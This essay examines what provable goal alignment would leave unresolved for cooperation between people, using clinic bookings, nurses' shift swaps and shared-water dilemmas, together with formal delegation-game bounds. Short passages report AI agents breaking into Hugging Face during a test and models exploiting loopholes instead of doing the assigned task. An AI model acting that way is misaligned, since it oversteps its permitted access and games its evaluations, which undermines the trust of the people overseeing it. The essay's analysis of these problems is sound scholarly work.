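# AI and human cooperation: the normative questions that goal alignment leaves open

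## What does goal alignment settle, and what does it leave open?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of the work concerns whether a single system pursues the goal given by the person directing it or a different goal that only looked similar during training. Other questions arise between people, because when many of them hand errands, negotiations and decisions to AI systems, those systems affect how people deal with one another, on what terms, and under whose rules. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and political scientists worked on versions of these questions long before AI was involved.

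We can find out which of these normative questions alignment research could answer by supposing that it has succeeded completely and seeing which questions remain. To do that, we first need to know what complete success would be.

### Agents, principals and the three steps of delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, whereas an ordinary language model only gives answers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the example of Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that ordered groceries and booked restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Both terms come from law and economics. In the common law, agency is a relationship in which both sides agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Economists define the terms more broadly, calling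 anyone who delegates a task a principal and anyone who takes it on an agent. The economists' sense suits software better because it doesn't require the software to consent.

Goal alignment is the condition in which an agent reliably pursues the goals its principal has specified. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call nearly the same thing direct alignment, and they divide delegation into three steps, any of which can fail:

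1. The principal works out what her goals are.
2. She conveys them to the agent.
3. The agent turns the goals it received into the right actions.

Their everyday examples show how each step can fail. Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network, gives it the goal of maximising user engagement, and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. The first step failed because he had not worked out in advance that he cared about polarisation. Tim, getting ready to go out at 11 p.m., tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother. The second step fails because his brother is listed as "Jonathan", so the phone calls his boss and wakes him. Ted wants a résumé filter without racial bias and leaves race out of the training data, but the third step fails because the filter still picks up race from names, addresses and schools.

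Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation is useful only if the agent has some freedom of action. An assistant that asked permission for every click would save no time. The same freedom makes a failure at any of the three steps serious.

A complete technical success would cover all of them. The agent would help Mark discover what he minds about, though that is partly Mark's own job. It would also know which Jon Tim meant and screen Ted's applicants without the bias. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, including under conditions that no evaluation contained. A provably aligned agent would also come with assurance about what it cannot be made to do in every situation it might meet.

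This is an assumption for the sake of argument, and present systems do not meet it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In a September statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company conceded that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which the rate of exploiting loopholes instead of doing the task ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some researchers doubt that a general guarantee of alignment is possible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*,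 argues from classical results about computability that no algorithm can certify every highly general system as safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also thinks general guarantees are out of reach, but grants that guarantees may be possible for narrow objectives under restricted conditions.

In Korinek and Balwit's second version of the story about Mark, he learns that his system polarises its users and leaves it running. The system affects users just as it did in the first version, but direct alignment now succeeds, where before it failed, because the system is doing what its principal wants. The effect on users matters to direct alignment only so far as Mark cares about it. Korinek and Balwit treat such effects on outsiders as a separate problem from direct alignment. The philosopher Julian Jonker has argued that AI's effect on how people cooperate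 deserves separate treatment even from value alignment, the wider aim of making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

### Cooperation, norms and institutions

Cooperation means acting together, or with regard to one another, in ways that can benefit everyone who takes part. Two families who take turns driving their children to school are cooperating. Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of others, whether or not anyone gives anything up. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating without giving anything up.

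Cooperating often means giving something up. In a social dilemma, each party does best by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. For example, each flatmate in a shared kitchen saves ten minutes by leaving their pans in the sink, whatever the others do, but if they all do this for a week, nobody can cook.

One reason people wash pans is a social norm, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think that they should. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) divides this account, which comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, into empirical expectations (what others will do), normative expectations (what others think one ought to do) and a conditional preference (wanting to follow the rule if those expectations hold). For example, a bakery customer prefers to queue if the others queue and would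 resent her pushing in. If everyone else started pushing, she would probably push too. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever others did or thought. A moral conviction is not quite the same as a norm either, since a man with a conviction against lying may refuse to lie even when everyone around him lies and expects him to.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what people do together, such as a court, a market or a workplace. The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game in a society and distinguished them from organisations, which are among the players. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, paid particular attention to the rules people actually use, since these can differ a good deal from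 the written ones. For example, a public library with a written schedule of fines may have a librarian who never charges children, and anyone who wants to understand how the library works needs to know about both.

### Technical and normative questions

An empirical question is about how things are, such as how many patients miss their appointments, and observation or experiment can in principle answer it. A normative question is about how things ought to be, such as whether a patient who has missed two appointments should go to the back of the line. Evidence is relevant to normative questions but isn't enough to answer them. In this case, it matters whether the patient missed her appointments because her bus didn't come.

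In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly divides value alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to encode. He then considers what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers could solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like afterwards. People who hold this thesis sometimes infer that the philosophical work can be postponed.

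Gabriel has doubts about the simple thesis. He concentrates on reinforcement learning, a training method that produces agents that maximise a numerical reward over time. This resembles the structure of utilitarian ethics, the view that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall. Rights, however, forbid doing certain things to a person even when doing them would raise the total, and it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to optimise will respect them. The choice of training method could therefore bias the choice of values. The assumption of provable goal alignment sets this worry aside, because the simple thesis holds for an agent that pursues exactly the goals it receives, whatever they are. This assumes a great deal about what engineers can achieve, but it still leaves the normative part of the problem open.

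Gabriel concludes that no body of human data will settle by itself what an AI system ought to do. Researchers have methods for an agent to infer goals from people's behaviour, and he thinks these are worth pursuing as technical projects. But somebody has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. What people do or believe may also be mistaken.

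### One hundred appointments, three hundred patients

Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments next week and 300 patients want one. Each patient has an AI assistant that provably does exactly what she tells it. Two hundred patients will still go without, whatever the assistants do. Goal alignment concerns whether an agent pursues a goal and doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it.

Should an assistant overbook, that is, take more slots than its patient needs? Suppose each day has a one-in-five chance of turning out to be impossible for a patient, the assistants reach the booking page in random order, and a slot given up late stays empty. A patient with one booking then sees the doctor 80% of the time. With bookings on two different days, she sees the doctor 96% of the time, because she misses out only if both days fail (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But when everyone takes two slots, they run out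 after 50 patients instead of 100. Her overall chance of seeing the doctor is roughly as follows.

| | The others book one slot each | The others book two slots each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her assistant books one | 27% | 13% |
| Her assistant books two | 32% | 16% |

Two bookings are better for her in either column. If every patient gives the instruction that is best for her, they all end up at 16% when they could have had 27%, and on average 52 of the 100 appointments go unused. This is a social dilemma, and the assistants are perfectly aligned in both the top left-hand and bottom right-hand cells. The clinic could check the one-in-five figure against its records, but it couldn't use them to determine whether a nurse on rotating shifts, who can't know her free days in advance, should be allowed a second booking when others are not.

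The clinic must also decide who should get the slots. First come, first served used to favour people who had time to wait on the telephone. If all 300 requests arrive within a second, it favours whoever has the fastest assistant. A lottery would give each patient one chance in three. Many people would prefer to go by medical need, but there is more than one way to do that. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last slot. Ann's health stands at 2 on a ten-point scale, and the appointment would raise it to 3. Ben's stands at 5 and would rise to 9. Korinek and Balwit describe two ways of scoring how well a group does. A utilitarian welfare function adds up everyone's welfare, so Ben gets the slot (2 + 9 = 11, against 3 + 5 = 8). A maximin function, which they link to the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person, so Ann gets it, because the lowest score is then 3 instead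 of 2. Both assistants are right to ask for the slot, but that doesn't help the clinic choose between their patients.

If the clinic does assign appointments by need, it has to ask about symptoms, and a patient can tell her assistant to describe a dull ache as severe pain. If she alone does this, she displaces somebody sicker. If most patients do it, the clinic can no longer tell from the answers who is sicker. Milder bluffs are harder to judge, such as the assistant claiming that she can only come on Tuesday when any day would do. People tolerate this from someone selling a car but tend to object to it from someone booking a doctor's appointment. Dönmez and Falenska describe norms as expectations that belong to particular contexts and roles, and it is unclear what patients expect of each other's assistants, or whether they have settled expectations yet.

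Kolt raises related questions about a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform: whether there are implicit limits on how the agent may do this, when it must come back for consent, and who is liable if someone gets hurt. A perfectly aligned agent would know any limits its user has in mind. But knowing what the user wants can't settle who is liable, because liability concerns other people.

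Before AI assistants came, a receptionist answered the clinic's telephone. She held back two slots every morning, noticed when a caller was more frightened than he admitted, and knew which patients rang only when it was serious. This discretion was undocumented but part of how the clinic worked. It also let her favour people she liked, and it depended on calls arriving one at a time. Großmann observes that many institutions rely on the time, money or labour that acting on a large scale normally takes, and that AI can reduce this friction enough to overwhelm them. Faced with 300 simultaneous, well-phrased requests, the clinic will probably publish a rule that software can apply. A researcher could check whether the receptionist's exceptions used to go to the sicker patients, but the result would not settle whether the clinic owes frightened callers a human being to talk to, even if software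 sorts them more accurately.

Someone also has to make the rules. The clinic could limit each patient to one booking, the company that sells the assistants could build that limit in, or a health ministry could impose it. The patients could also vote, although Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what any method of combining their rankings can do. If anything, perfect goal alignment makes the choice of who makes the rules more pressing, because the assistants answer to the patients and will follow the clinic's rule only if the patients want them to. Even if one of these parties could enforce a rule, that would not show that it had the right to make it.

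Two such clinics could run very differently. In the first, each patient holds one booking, a doctor ranks patients by need, nobody bluffs, and a receptionist reserves a few slots under rules the patients have approved. In the second, the fastest assistant gets the slot, double bookings and invented symptoms are routine, and the software company sets the terms. Patients give different instructions in the two clinics, but in both, the assistants do exactly what their patients instruct. Someone who knew only that all 600 assistants were aligned could not tell which clinic was which, let alone which had the better arrangements.

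Even if the second clinic goes badly, its assistants can still count as aligned, because the target has to be fixed beforehand and they did well by that measure. Großmann warns against reconstructing what people "really" intended after seeing how things turned out. If observers may do that, almost any harm counts as misalignment, and the word no longer names a property anyone could test.

A better reply is that the patients could be more considerate. If each told her assistant to get a slot *unless somebody else needs it more*, much of the trouble would go away. Korinek and Balwit agree that the gap between private and social goals closes when principals are perfectly altruistic. But in that case the patients' goodwill closes the gap, since their assistants were just as well aligned when the instructions were selfish. Goodwill also doesn't settle the question of Ann and Ben, because considerate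 people can disagree about what it means to need a slot more. Korinek and Balwit add that an altruist who misjudges what others want effectively becomes a dictator.

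## Is AI's effect on cooperation a separate problem from value alignment?

The clinic's assistants were aligned in a narrow sense, since each pursued the goals of one patient. Value alignment is a wider aim. People's values include how they treat one another, so one might expect a system aligned with human values to look after cooperation as well. Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, argues that we shouldn't count on it. He uses *social alignment* for the aim that introducing AI should have a desirable effect on how people cooperate, and he wants researchers to pursue it as a project of its own. His argument has three premises:

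1. In practice, AI safety research has left out AI's effect on cooperation.
2. Conceptually, social alignment is not simply value alignment with cooperation as the goal.
3. Normatively, cooperation between people is important.

The premise that social alignment is separate from value alignment is the hardest to defend, but the conclusion that social alignment is neglected may not depend on it, because social alignment could be a neglected part of value alignment.

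Jonker supports the practical premise by listing what alignment researchers work on: whether an agent will exploit a badly specified reward, whether it will let people shut it down, whether it can learn values from behaviour or from human ratings, and whether it will seek power. All of these concern the engineering of the system itself. The list is an illustration rather than a survey of the field, but others had noticed similar gaps. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) criticised research for concentrating on individual artifacts, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) noted that most technical discussion is about one person with one agent. The premise has become less true since Jonker wrote. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts institutions at the centre of the alignment problem.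 But *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) still finds the institutional side comparatively short of theory.

Jonker draws on the social contract tradition for his normative premise. Followers of Thomas Hobbes hold that people have reason to accept morality and the state because everyone gains from cooperating, and Rawls described a just society as a fair system of cooperation. Jonker uses the term *basic social cooperation* for the kind that a stable and fair society depends on. He assumes, without claiming to prove, that it is valuable in itself. He doesn't infer that people should cooperate more than they do now. His argument requires only that we should be wary of whatever threatens the cooperation we have.

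### The cooperative interface

An interface is the part of a machine that people use to get it to do things, such as a car's steering wheel or a computer's keyboard. Jonker extends the idea to the things people use to get cooperation from one another. This *cooperative interface* consists of the technology, physical surroundings, rules and habits that together determine when people can cooperate, how easily, and in what style.

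When a driver wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car, the lever behind her steering wheel is part of her car's interface. The flashing light it switches on is part of the cooperative interface, because the other driver sees it and can slow down for her. A clear windscreen is also part of the cooperative interface, since it lets the two drivers read each other's faces, and so is the design of the junction. At a four-way stop, drivers have to work out between themselves who goes first, which takes attention but may save time when there is little traffic. Traffic lights leave them much less to work out. An engineer can measure which design causes fewer delays and collisions, but can't tell us from those measurements whether we should want a junction that depends on drivers' courtesy. People who practise giving way at junctions may also become more considerate elsewhere. Jonker treats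 that as an open empirical question, which raises a normative one about how much such a benefit would be worth.

An open office door can also be a signal, which colleagues take as an invitation because the person inside could have shut it. An open-plan office brings people closer together but removes this signal. Jonker cites a 2018 study by Bernstein and Turban, who found that open offices led people to talk less face to face and send more electronic messages. Whether they cooperated less depends on what counts as cooperating in that office.

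His third example is the assembly line, which lets a factory coordinate far more workers but makes it harder for them to talk to each other or find meaning in what they do. It isn't obvious whether cooperation has gone up or down. The line replaces one kind of cooperation with another, and to judge the change we have to decide which kinds we value.

None of these devices is faulty. The factory owner wanted a conveyor belt that moves parts past workers, and he got one. This is why Jonker thinks a technology can match people's preferences without improving the cooperative interface. He also doubts that anyone can predict a technology's effects just by thinking about them, because small details matter. In a 1996 experiment he cites, people cooperated less with computer partners than with humans, but they cooperated more with a computer that had a human voice or face.

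### Work as production and as practice

Jonker focuses mainly on the workplace, where he thinks cooperation has two functions. One is productive. Firms exist because people can often make things more cheaply as a team than by bargaining over every task in a market. Early theories of the firm emphasised managers' authority over workers, but Jonker prefers a later model by the economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in which a firm is a network of contracts with someone at the centre who coordinates the team.

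The other function is pedagogical, meaning that people learn at work how to live with their fellow citizens. Most people have to work, and most workers have to get along with strangers whose backgrounds and opinions differ from their own. Jonker thinks it is no coincidence that American civil rights law, particularly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, concentrated on workplaces. Work also gives people loose acquaintances, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a lot of information, including news of jobs, travels through them. Some jobs also give people practice in reasoning with others and making responsible choices. Almond and Verba argued in 1963 that people who have a say at work are more willing to appeal to officials or organise a lobby group. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because confident people may be more willing to do these things anyway and also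 better at getting jobs that give them a say.

AI could help with production and harm the learning. Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward swap shifts by asking each other. This takes time and sometimes goes wrong, but a new nurse finds out who has small children and who she owes a favour, and she learns how to ask something of a colleague she doesn't much like. Then each nurse gets an AI assistant that does exactly what she wants, and the assistants settle all the swaps overnight. The rota improves because the nurses no longer have to arrange it among themselves, but this also gives them less practice at dealing with each other. Jonker describes this trade-off in general terms and asks what balance a workplace should strike. He doesn't answer because he thinks we first need to know more about how AI affects cooperation at work.

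Jonker concedes that other institutions might teach cooperation as well as work does, or better, but he argues that nobody should expect them to take over automatically. In a world without jobs, for instance, a government that wanted people of different races to deal fairly with each other would have to find a substitute for laws about hiring and promotion.

### Two conjectures

Jonker makes two conjectures about how AI and automation affect the cooperative interface. The first is that they redistribute social capital, the advantages people get from their position in a network, by replacing personal ties with impersonal intermediaries. People who used to bring others together lose their advantage, while outsiders may gain access.

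He illustrates this with financial trading. Traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange once stood in a pit and shouted their orders. Being tall and loud helped, and so did having a good reputation and returning favours. The first proposal for an electronic exchange copied the pit so closely that each trader would have had a named avatar, which could stand in only one pit at a time. On a modern exchange, anyone can trade from anywhere without knowing who is on the other side, and high-frequency algorithms account for around half the volume on American exchanges. In the government bond market, by contrast, a bank that wants to buy treasuries must go through a dealer, and Jonker finds that the participants still have fairly close relationships.

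The bond market is a useful comparison, but it makes the conjecture harder to confirm. Bond and futures traders differ both in how much they have automated and in the rules about who may trade with whom, and either difference could explain why bond traders' relationships lasted. Trading also began moving to screens in the 1980s, long before today's AI. Jonker sees a similar shift from long relationships to anonymous auctions in advertising, but he acknowledges that the writers he relies on don't attribute it to AI.

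Jonker's second conjecture is that AI changes the norms between people, so that they come to treat each other more as they treat AI agents. He starts from evidence that people treat AI agents as if they were human and pick up many of their biases about one another from their surroundings. If both are true, AI agents that seem human may become another source of bias. His example is gender. Amazon and Apple gave their assistants, Alexa and Siri, features that marked them as female. Experiments have found that people assign a gender to a robot from details like pink or grey lips, and then judge its credibility and emotional intelligence accordingly. Someone who gives orders to a female-sounding assistant all day might therefore come to expect more service from women.

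Jonker states this conjecture more strongly in his introduction, where he writes that automation *erodes* norms of cooperation. Even if the gender example held up, it wouldn't establish this, because stereotypes about who should do which job could get worse while people cooperated as much as before, though on less fair terms.

He doesn't claim to have tested either conjecture, and calls his evidence for the one about norms circumstantial. He also doesn't think AI must have these effects, since they would depend on the society that adopts it.

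### An agent that already weighs everything

One objection to treating AI's effect on cooperation as a separate problem is that if people value cooperation, engineers can add it to the values that a system should respect. Jonker is willing to concede this and keep the separate label as a "rallying cry" for neglected questions, but he also gives three reasons for thinking that the objection is mistaken. First, AI's effect on cooperation depends on how people and institutions respond, which is outside the system that engineers are aligning. Second, it depends on the accumulated effects of many systems, even if no single one does harm. Third, value alignment assumes that people already have goals, but people form and revise many of their goals by cooperating.

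To test these reasons, we should grant the objector the best agent imaginable. Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark they call ideal social alignment, in which society has a complete ranking of all the choices an AI system might face and operates the system itself. The operator and society therefore want the same things. Suppose the nurses' assistants meet this standard. They foresee that nurses who stop asking each other for favours will drift apart, and they give this exactly the weight it has in society's ranking.

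Jonker's point about human responses doesn't hold for such assistants. A chess program takes its opponent's moves into account even though the opponent isn't part of the program, and an assistant could take nurses' responses into account in the same way. The engineers might need a sociologist to help predict those responses, but that work would still be part of value alignment.

The point about accumulation holds up better. Imagine that the ward's 20 nurses have a monthly meeting to plan their holidays, which is worth holding only if at least 10 of them come. All 20 would be better off if it went ahead, and every assistant cares about all 20 nurses. But if an assistant expects only four others to come, it correctly advises its own nurse to stay away, because five is too few and she would waste her afternoon. All 20 assistants may reason this way, and the meetings would then stop even though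 each assistant correctly judged the effects of its own advice.

The assistants could avoid this by planning together. Someone would then have to design and assess them as a group as well as individually. Osoba and colleagues call for this sort of assessment, but they describe their aim as the *value alignment* of whole systems. So the objector can accept that accumulation is a reason to look at more than one agent at once without accepting a separate kind of alignment.

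The objector has more difficulty accounting for how goals form. An assistant can only weigh effects by some set of values. Suppose that the nurses who remember asking each other for favours miss it, while those who trained later think it sounds like a nuisance. The assistants have then made the ward worse by the older nurses' values and better by the younger nurses'. Even if an assistant predicted both judgments perfectly, the predictions would not determine which one it should use. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where AI systems influence the values by which people will later judge them. According to *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the usual debate about value alignment overlooks the fact that social values change as people interact with technology.

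The objector can respond by giving the assistants a rule for this as well, such as going by what the nurses would want if they had experienced both arrangements and thought it over. The assistants could then proceed. But somebody chose this rule, and a different one, such as going by whatever the current staff want, might have produced a different ward. Proving that the assistants follow the rule doesn't show that it was the right one. Jonker makes a similar point about people who would treat cooperation as a higher-order goal and hand it to the engineers. Social alignment doesn't aim to maximise cooperation, or even to preserve it. He objects to assuming in advance how a change in cooperation should be judged, because that is one of the questions he wants people to study.

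The objector is therefore right that value alignment, defined widely enough, can include AI's effect on cooperation. Gabriel counts the choice of values as half of the alignment problem, and Jonker's questions would fit there. But the objector can't show that building the all-weighing agent would answer those questions, because the agent needs the answers before it can start weighing.

Jonker also asks how alignment methods affect cooperation. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters come from one part of society but everybody uses the model, others may come to see the raters' values as more legitimate than their own, or may resent them. A developer who measured only how well the model matched its raters would miss both effects.

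### Other ways of drawing the line

Korinek and Balwit wrote about "social alignment" a year before Jonker but used the term differently. For them, a system is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Social alignment differs from direct alignment in that it accounts for *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Korinek and Balwit don't want to eliminate all externalities. A system that displaces some jobs may be worth having if it creates enough value, and a company may take customers from a rival because society has decided to allow competition.

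No society has a complete ranking of all its choices, so this definition of social alignment uses a partial one. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. An AI system is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts the part of the ranking on which people agree. This makes the definition usable, but it leaves many of Jonker's questions open because they concern choices on which people disagree. Nearly everyone prefers fewer collisions at a junction, but if people disagree about whether drivers should rely on courtesy or on traffic lights, a system that chooses either can count as socially aligned. And if every nurse on the ward agreed to the shift-swapping assistants, there may be no externality to correct, except perhaps the effect on the nurses' future colleagues.

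On enforcement, Korinek and Balwit argue that norms binding the people who operate AI systems extend to what the systems do, so a civilian who may not kill may not program a robot to kill either. But old norms may not cover new capabilities. For example, a law against watching everyone would have been redundant when surveillance took a lot of labour. They therefore want society to impose some norms on AI systems directly. They think this could also make certain wrongs easier to catch, since checking an algorithm for bias is simpler than checking many individual loan officers.

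Gabriel and Ghazavi call for thinking about "social value alignment", which Jonker interprets as a demand that alignment methods include everyone's values, not only those of the user or a technological elite. On the ward, this would mean consulting all 20 nurses before setting up the assistants. Jonker is also concerned with what happens afterwards to the nurses and the values they expressed.

Changing the AI system alone may not be enough if the organisation around it has the wrong aims. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a social network whose user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software registers this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even software that did exactly what the company wanted would serve the user badly. They therefore propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems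 and institutions with what people value.

Much of their argument is about how to represent values. A ranking of preferences doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another, so it can't distinguish a woman who puts her career first out of ambition from one who does so because she is giving in to pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" contain reasons only if a reader supplies them. Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which have enough structure to separate values from passing impulses and to represent how one value supports another. They hope such models could also distinguish changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation or drift.

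If that worked, it would help with the nurses whose values changed after the assistants arrived. Edelman and colleagues' most developed example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult decision. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging evidence that people accept the process, though people can accept a procedure that gets the answer wrong. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

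LaCroix thinks the usual division of alignment into a technical and a normative problem is misleading. He sorts the ways that delegating to an AI system can go wrong into three "axes". The *objectives* axis concerns whether the system's formal objective captures what people really want from it. The *information* axis concerns whether people can observe and check what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. Software that predicts crime can go wrong on all three. It uses past arrests as a measure of crime, although arrests also reflect where the police already patrol. Residents can't inspect how it works, and the people it affects most have the least power to correct it.

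According to LaCroix, encoding values and choosing which ones to encode both belong to the objectives axis. Even if we solved both problems, people could still withhold information from each other and fight over authority. He is right that choosing values for a system doesn't determine who should have authority over it. But who should have authority is also a normative question, so his argument challenges a narrow idea of the normative problem, not the distinction between empirical and normative questions.

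A proof of goal alignment would remove much of the difficulty on the objectives axis and some of it on the information axis, but none of it on the principals axis. LaCroix expects the difficulty on the principals axis to grow as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts these systems with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which had an easily formalised goal and few people with a direct stake in it. He thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment for general systems. He wants us to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and what is given up to achieve it, and to keep asking through audits, incident reports and public consultation. A fair procedure for choosing a system's goals would help, but it wouldn't make the system easier to inspect, and people with more expertise would probably still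 have more influence over it. The ward shows a limit of his three axes, because the nurses may all be satisfied principals of assistants that they fully understand and still lose the habit of helping each other.

Großmann uses a narrower idea of alignment and makes three objections to it. First, it isn't well defined, because human values conflict and change. Second, even with a fixed target, alignment isn't solvable, because there are no general guarantees. Third, meeting the target wouldn't be sufficient, because aligned systems can cause harm through their interactions with each other and with people. If we assume provable goal alignment, we set aside his doubts about guarantees, but his argument about sufficiency still applies.

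He supports that argument partly with simulations. In one, AI agents that each had a default position conformed to one another until the whole population had moved to the opposite position. In another, organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse by ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so they don't show what perfectly aligned agents would do. More generally, he argues that alignment doesn't "compose". A guarantee that each agent is aligned doesn't extend to the group, as the nurses' meeting illustrates on a small scale, and a guarantee for the group may not hold once it interacts with human institutions. Großmann concludes that developers and institutions should keep monitoring AI's effects on society after deployment and be ready to adapt,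 instead of relying on certification in advance.

Großmann defines alignment to exclude institutions and finds it insufficient, whereas LaCroix, like Edelman and colleagues, includes them and finds the task much larger than engineering. They disagree partly about what "alignment" means, since all of them would want the hospital to pay attention to what happens on the ward after the assistants arrive. But Edelman and colleagues also hope that a good enough model of people's values could guide AI systems in unforeseen situations, while Großmann doubts that any fixed target would stay right for long. One could test this by modelling the nurses' values before the assistants arrive, then returning after five years to see whether the model correctly identifies which of their changes of mind the nurses themselves endorse.

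## Can agents that serve their principals perfectly still make them all worse off?

Two farms draw water from the same tank, and each farmer has an AI agent that controls her valve and always does what is best for her. If both agents hold back, the tank refills overnight and each farmer ends up with a harvest worth 3. If both draw freely, the tank runs low and each harvest is worth 1. If only one draws freely, its farmer gets 4 and the other gets nothing. One farmer's harvest therefore looks like this:

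| | The other agent holds back | The other agent draws freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her agent holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Her agent draws freely | 4 | 1 |

Each agent controls only one valve. Drawing freely gives its farmer 4 instead of 3 if the other agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent also draws freely. An agent that serves its farmer perfectly will therefore draw freely whatever it expects the other to do. Both farmers get 1, although both would have got 3 if the agents had held back. Neither farmer can blame her own agent, because she would have got nothing if it alone had held back.

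Game theorists call this kind of social dilemma a prisoner's dilemma. The only *Nash equilibrium* here, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action, is for both valves to be open. The farmers would face the same temptation if they worked the valves themselves, though they might resist it out of neighbourliness. An agent told to get the best harvest for its farmer has no such reason to resist.

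### Control and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, worked out how large such losses can be and what they depend on. In a delegation game, each of several principals hands all decisions to its own agent. One set of payoffs describes what the agents pursue, and another describes what the same outcomes are worth to the principals. The principals can do worse because an agent doesn't act as its principal wants (a control problem) or because the agents don't work well together (a cooperation problem). Either problem can come from the agents' goals or their abilities, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

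| Measure | What it measures | The two farms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual alignment (IA) | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability (IC) | How close an agent comes to the best response to what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest average payoff | about 0.1 |
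| Collective capability (CC) | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff available | 0 |

Individual alignment ranges from 0, when agent and principal rank all outcomes and gambles between outcomes in exactly opposite ways, to 1, when they rank them identically. Multiplying all of a farmer's payoffs by ten wouldn't change what she prefers, so Sourbut and colleagues rescale payoffs before comparing them. The farms' collective alignment is low (0.11 on the scale from the paper's experiments) because the farmers disagree about who should get to draw alone. They agree only that 3 each is better than 1 each.

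Sourbut and colleagues prove that the measures are independent, in the sense that any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. So we can't learn how well agents will cooperate by proving that each one is aligned and competent by itself, or by testing them one at a time. To estimate both kinds of capability, researchers have to watch the agents act alone and together, and even then Sourbut and colleagues found capability much harder to estimate than alignment.

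### How much principals can lose

The farmers lose a good deal, but they could lose more. Sourbut and colleagues' Lemma 2 covers games with two agents and two actions in which control is perfect (IA = 1 and IC = 1 for both agents). For any positive number *x*, however small, there is such a game with a single equilibrium σ in which

$$\frac{\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)}{\hat w_+-\hat w_-}=1-x$$

Here ŵ is the principals' average payoff. The numerator is the highest available average minus the average at the equilibrium. The denominator is the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once, minus the average if everyone got their worst. For the farms, the fraction is (3 − 1) / (4 − 0) = 1/2, so they lose half of the range in the denominator.

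The loss can approach the whole range. Suppose each farmer got 3.96 if both agents held back and 0.04 if both drew freely, with the other payoffs as before. An agent would then gain only 0.04 for its farmer by drawing freely, whatever the other agent did. But an agent that serves its principal perfectly takes every advantage, however small, so both agents would draw freely and the farmers would lose 98% of the range.

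Agents that serve their principals perfectly can make them all worse off even when the principals' interests clash less sharply than the farmers' do. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a game called the Traveller's Dilemma. In the usual version, an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller separately to name a value from 2 to 100 dollars. It pays both of them the lower figure, plus 2 dollars to the one who named it and minus 2 to the other. If both say 100, both get 100. But if one says 100, the other does better by saying 99, which pays 101. In the same way, 98 is a better answer to 99, and this continues until both claim 2. The travellers want almost the same thing, since both do well when both claims are high. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, and so does the share of the range that they lose.

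Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the principals' loss in any delegation game:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)\le\frac{4K}{n}\,\hat m^{\top}(1-IA)+r^{*}\big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R(\sigma)$$

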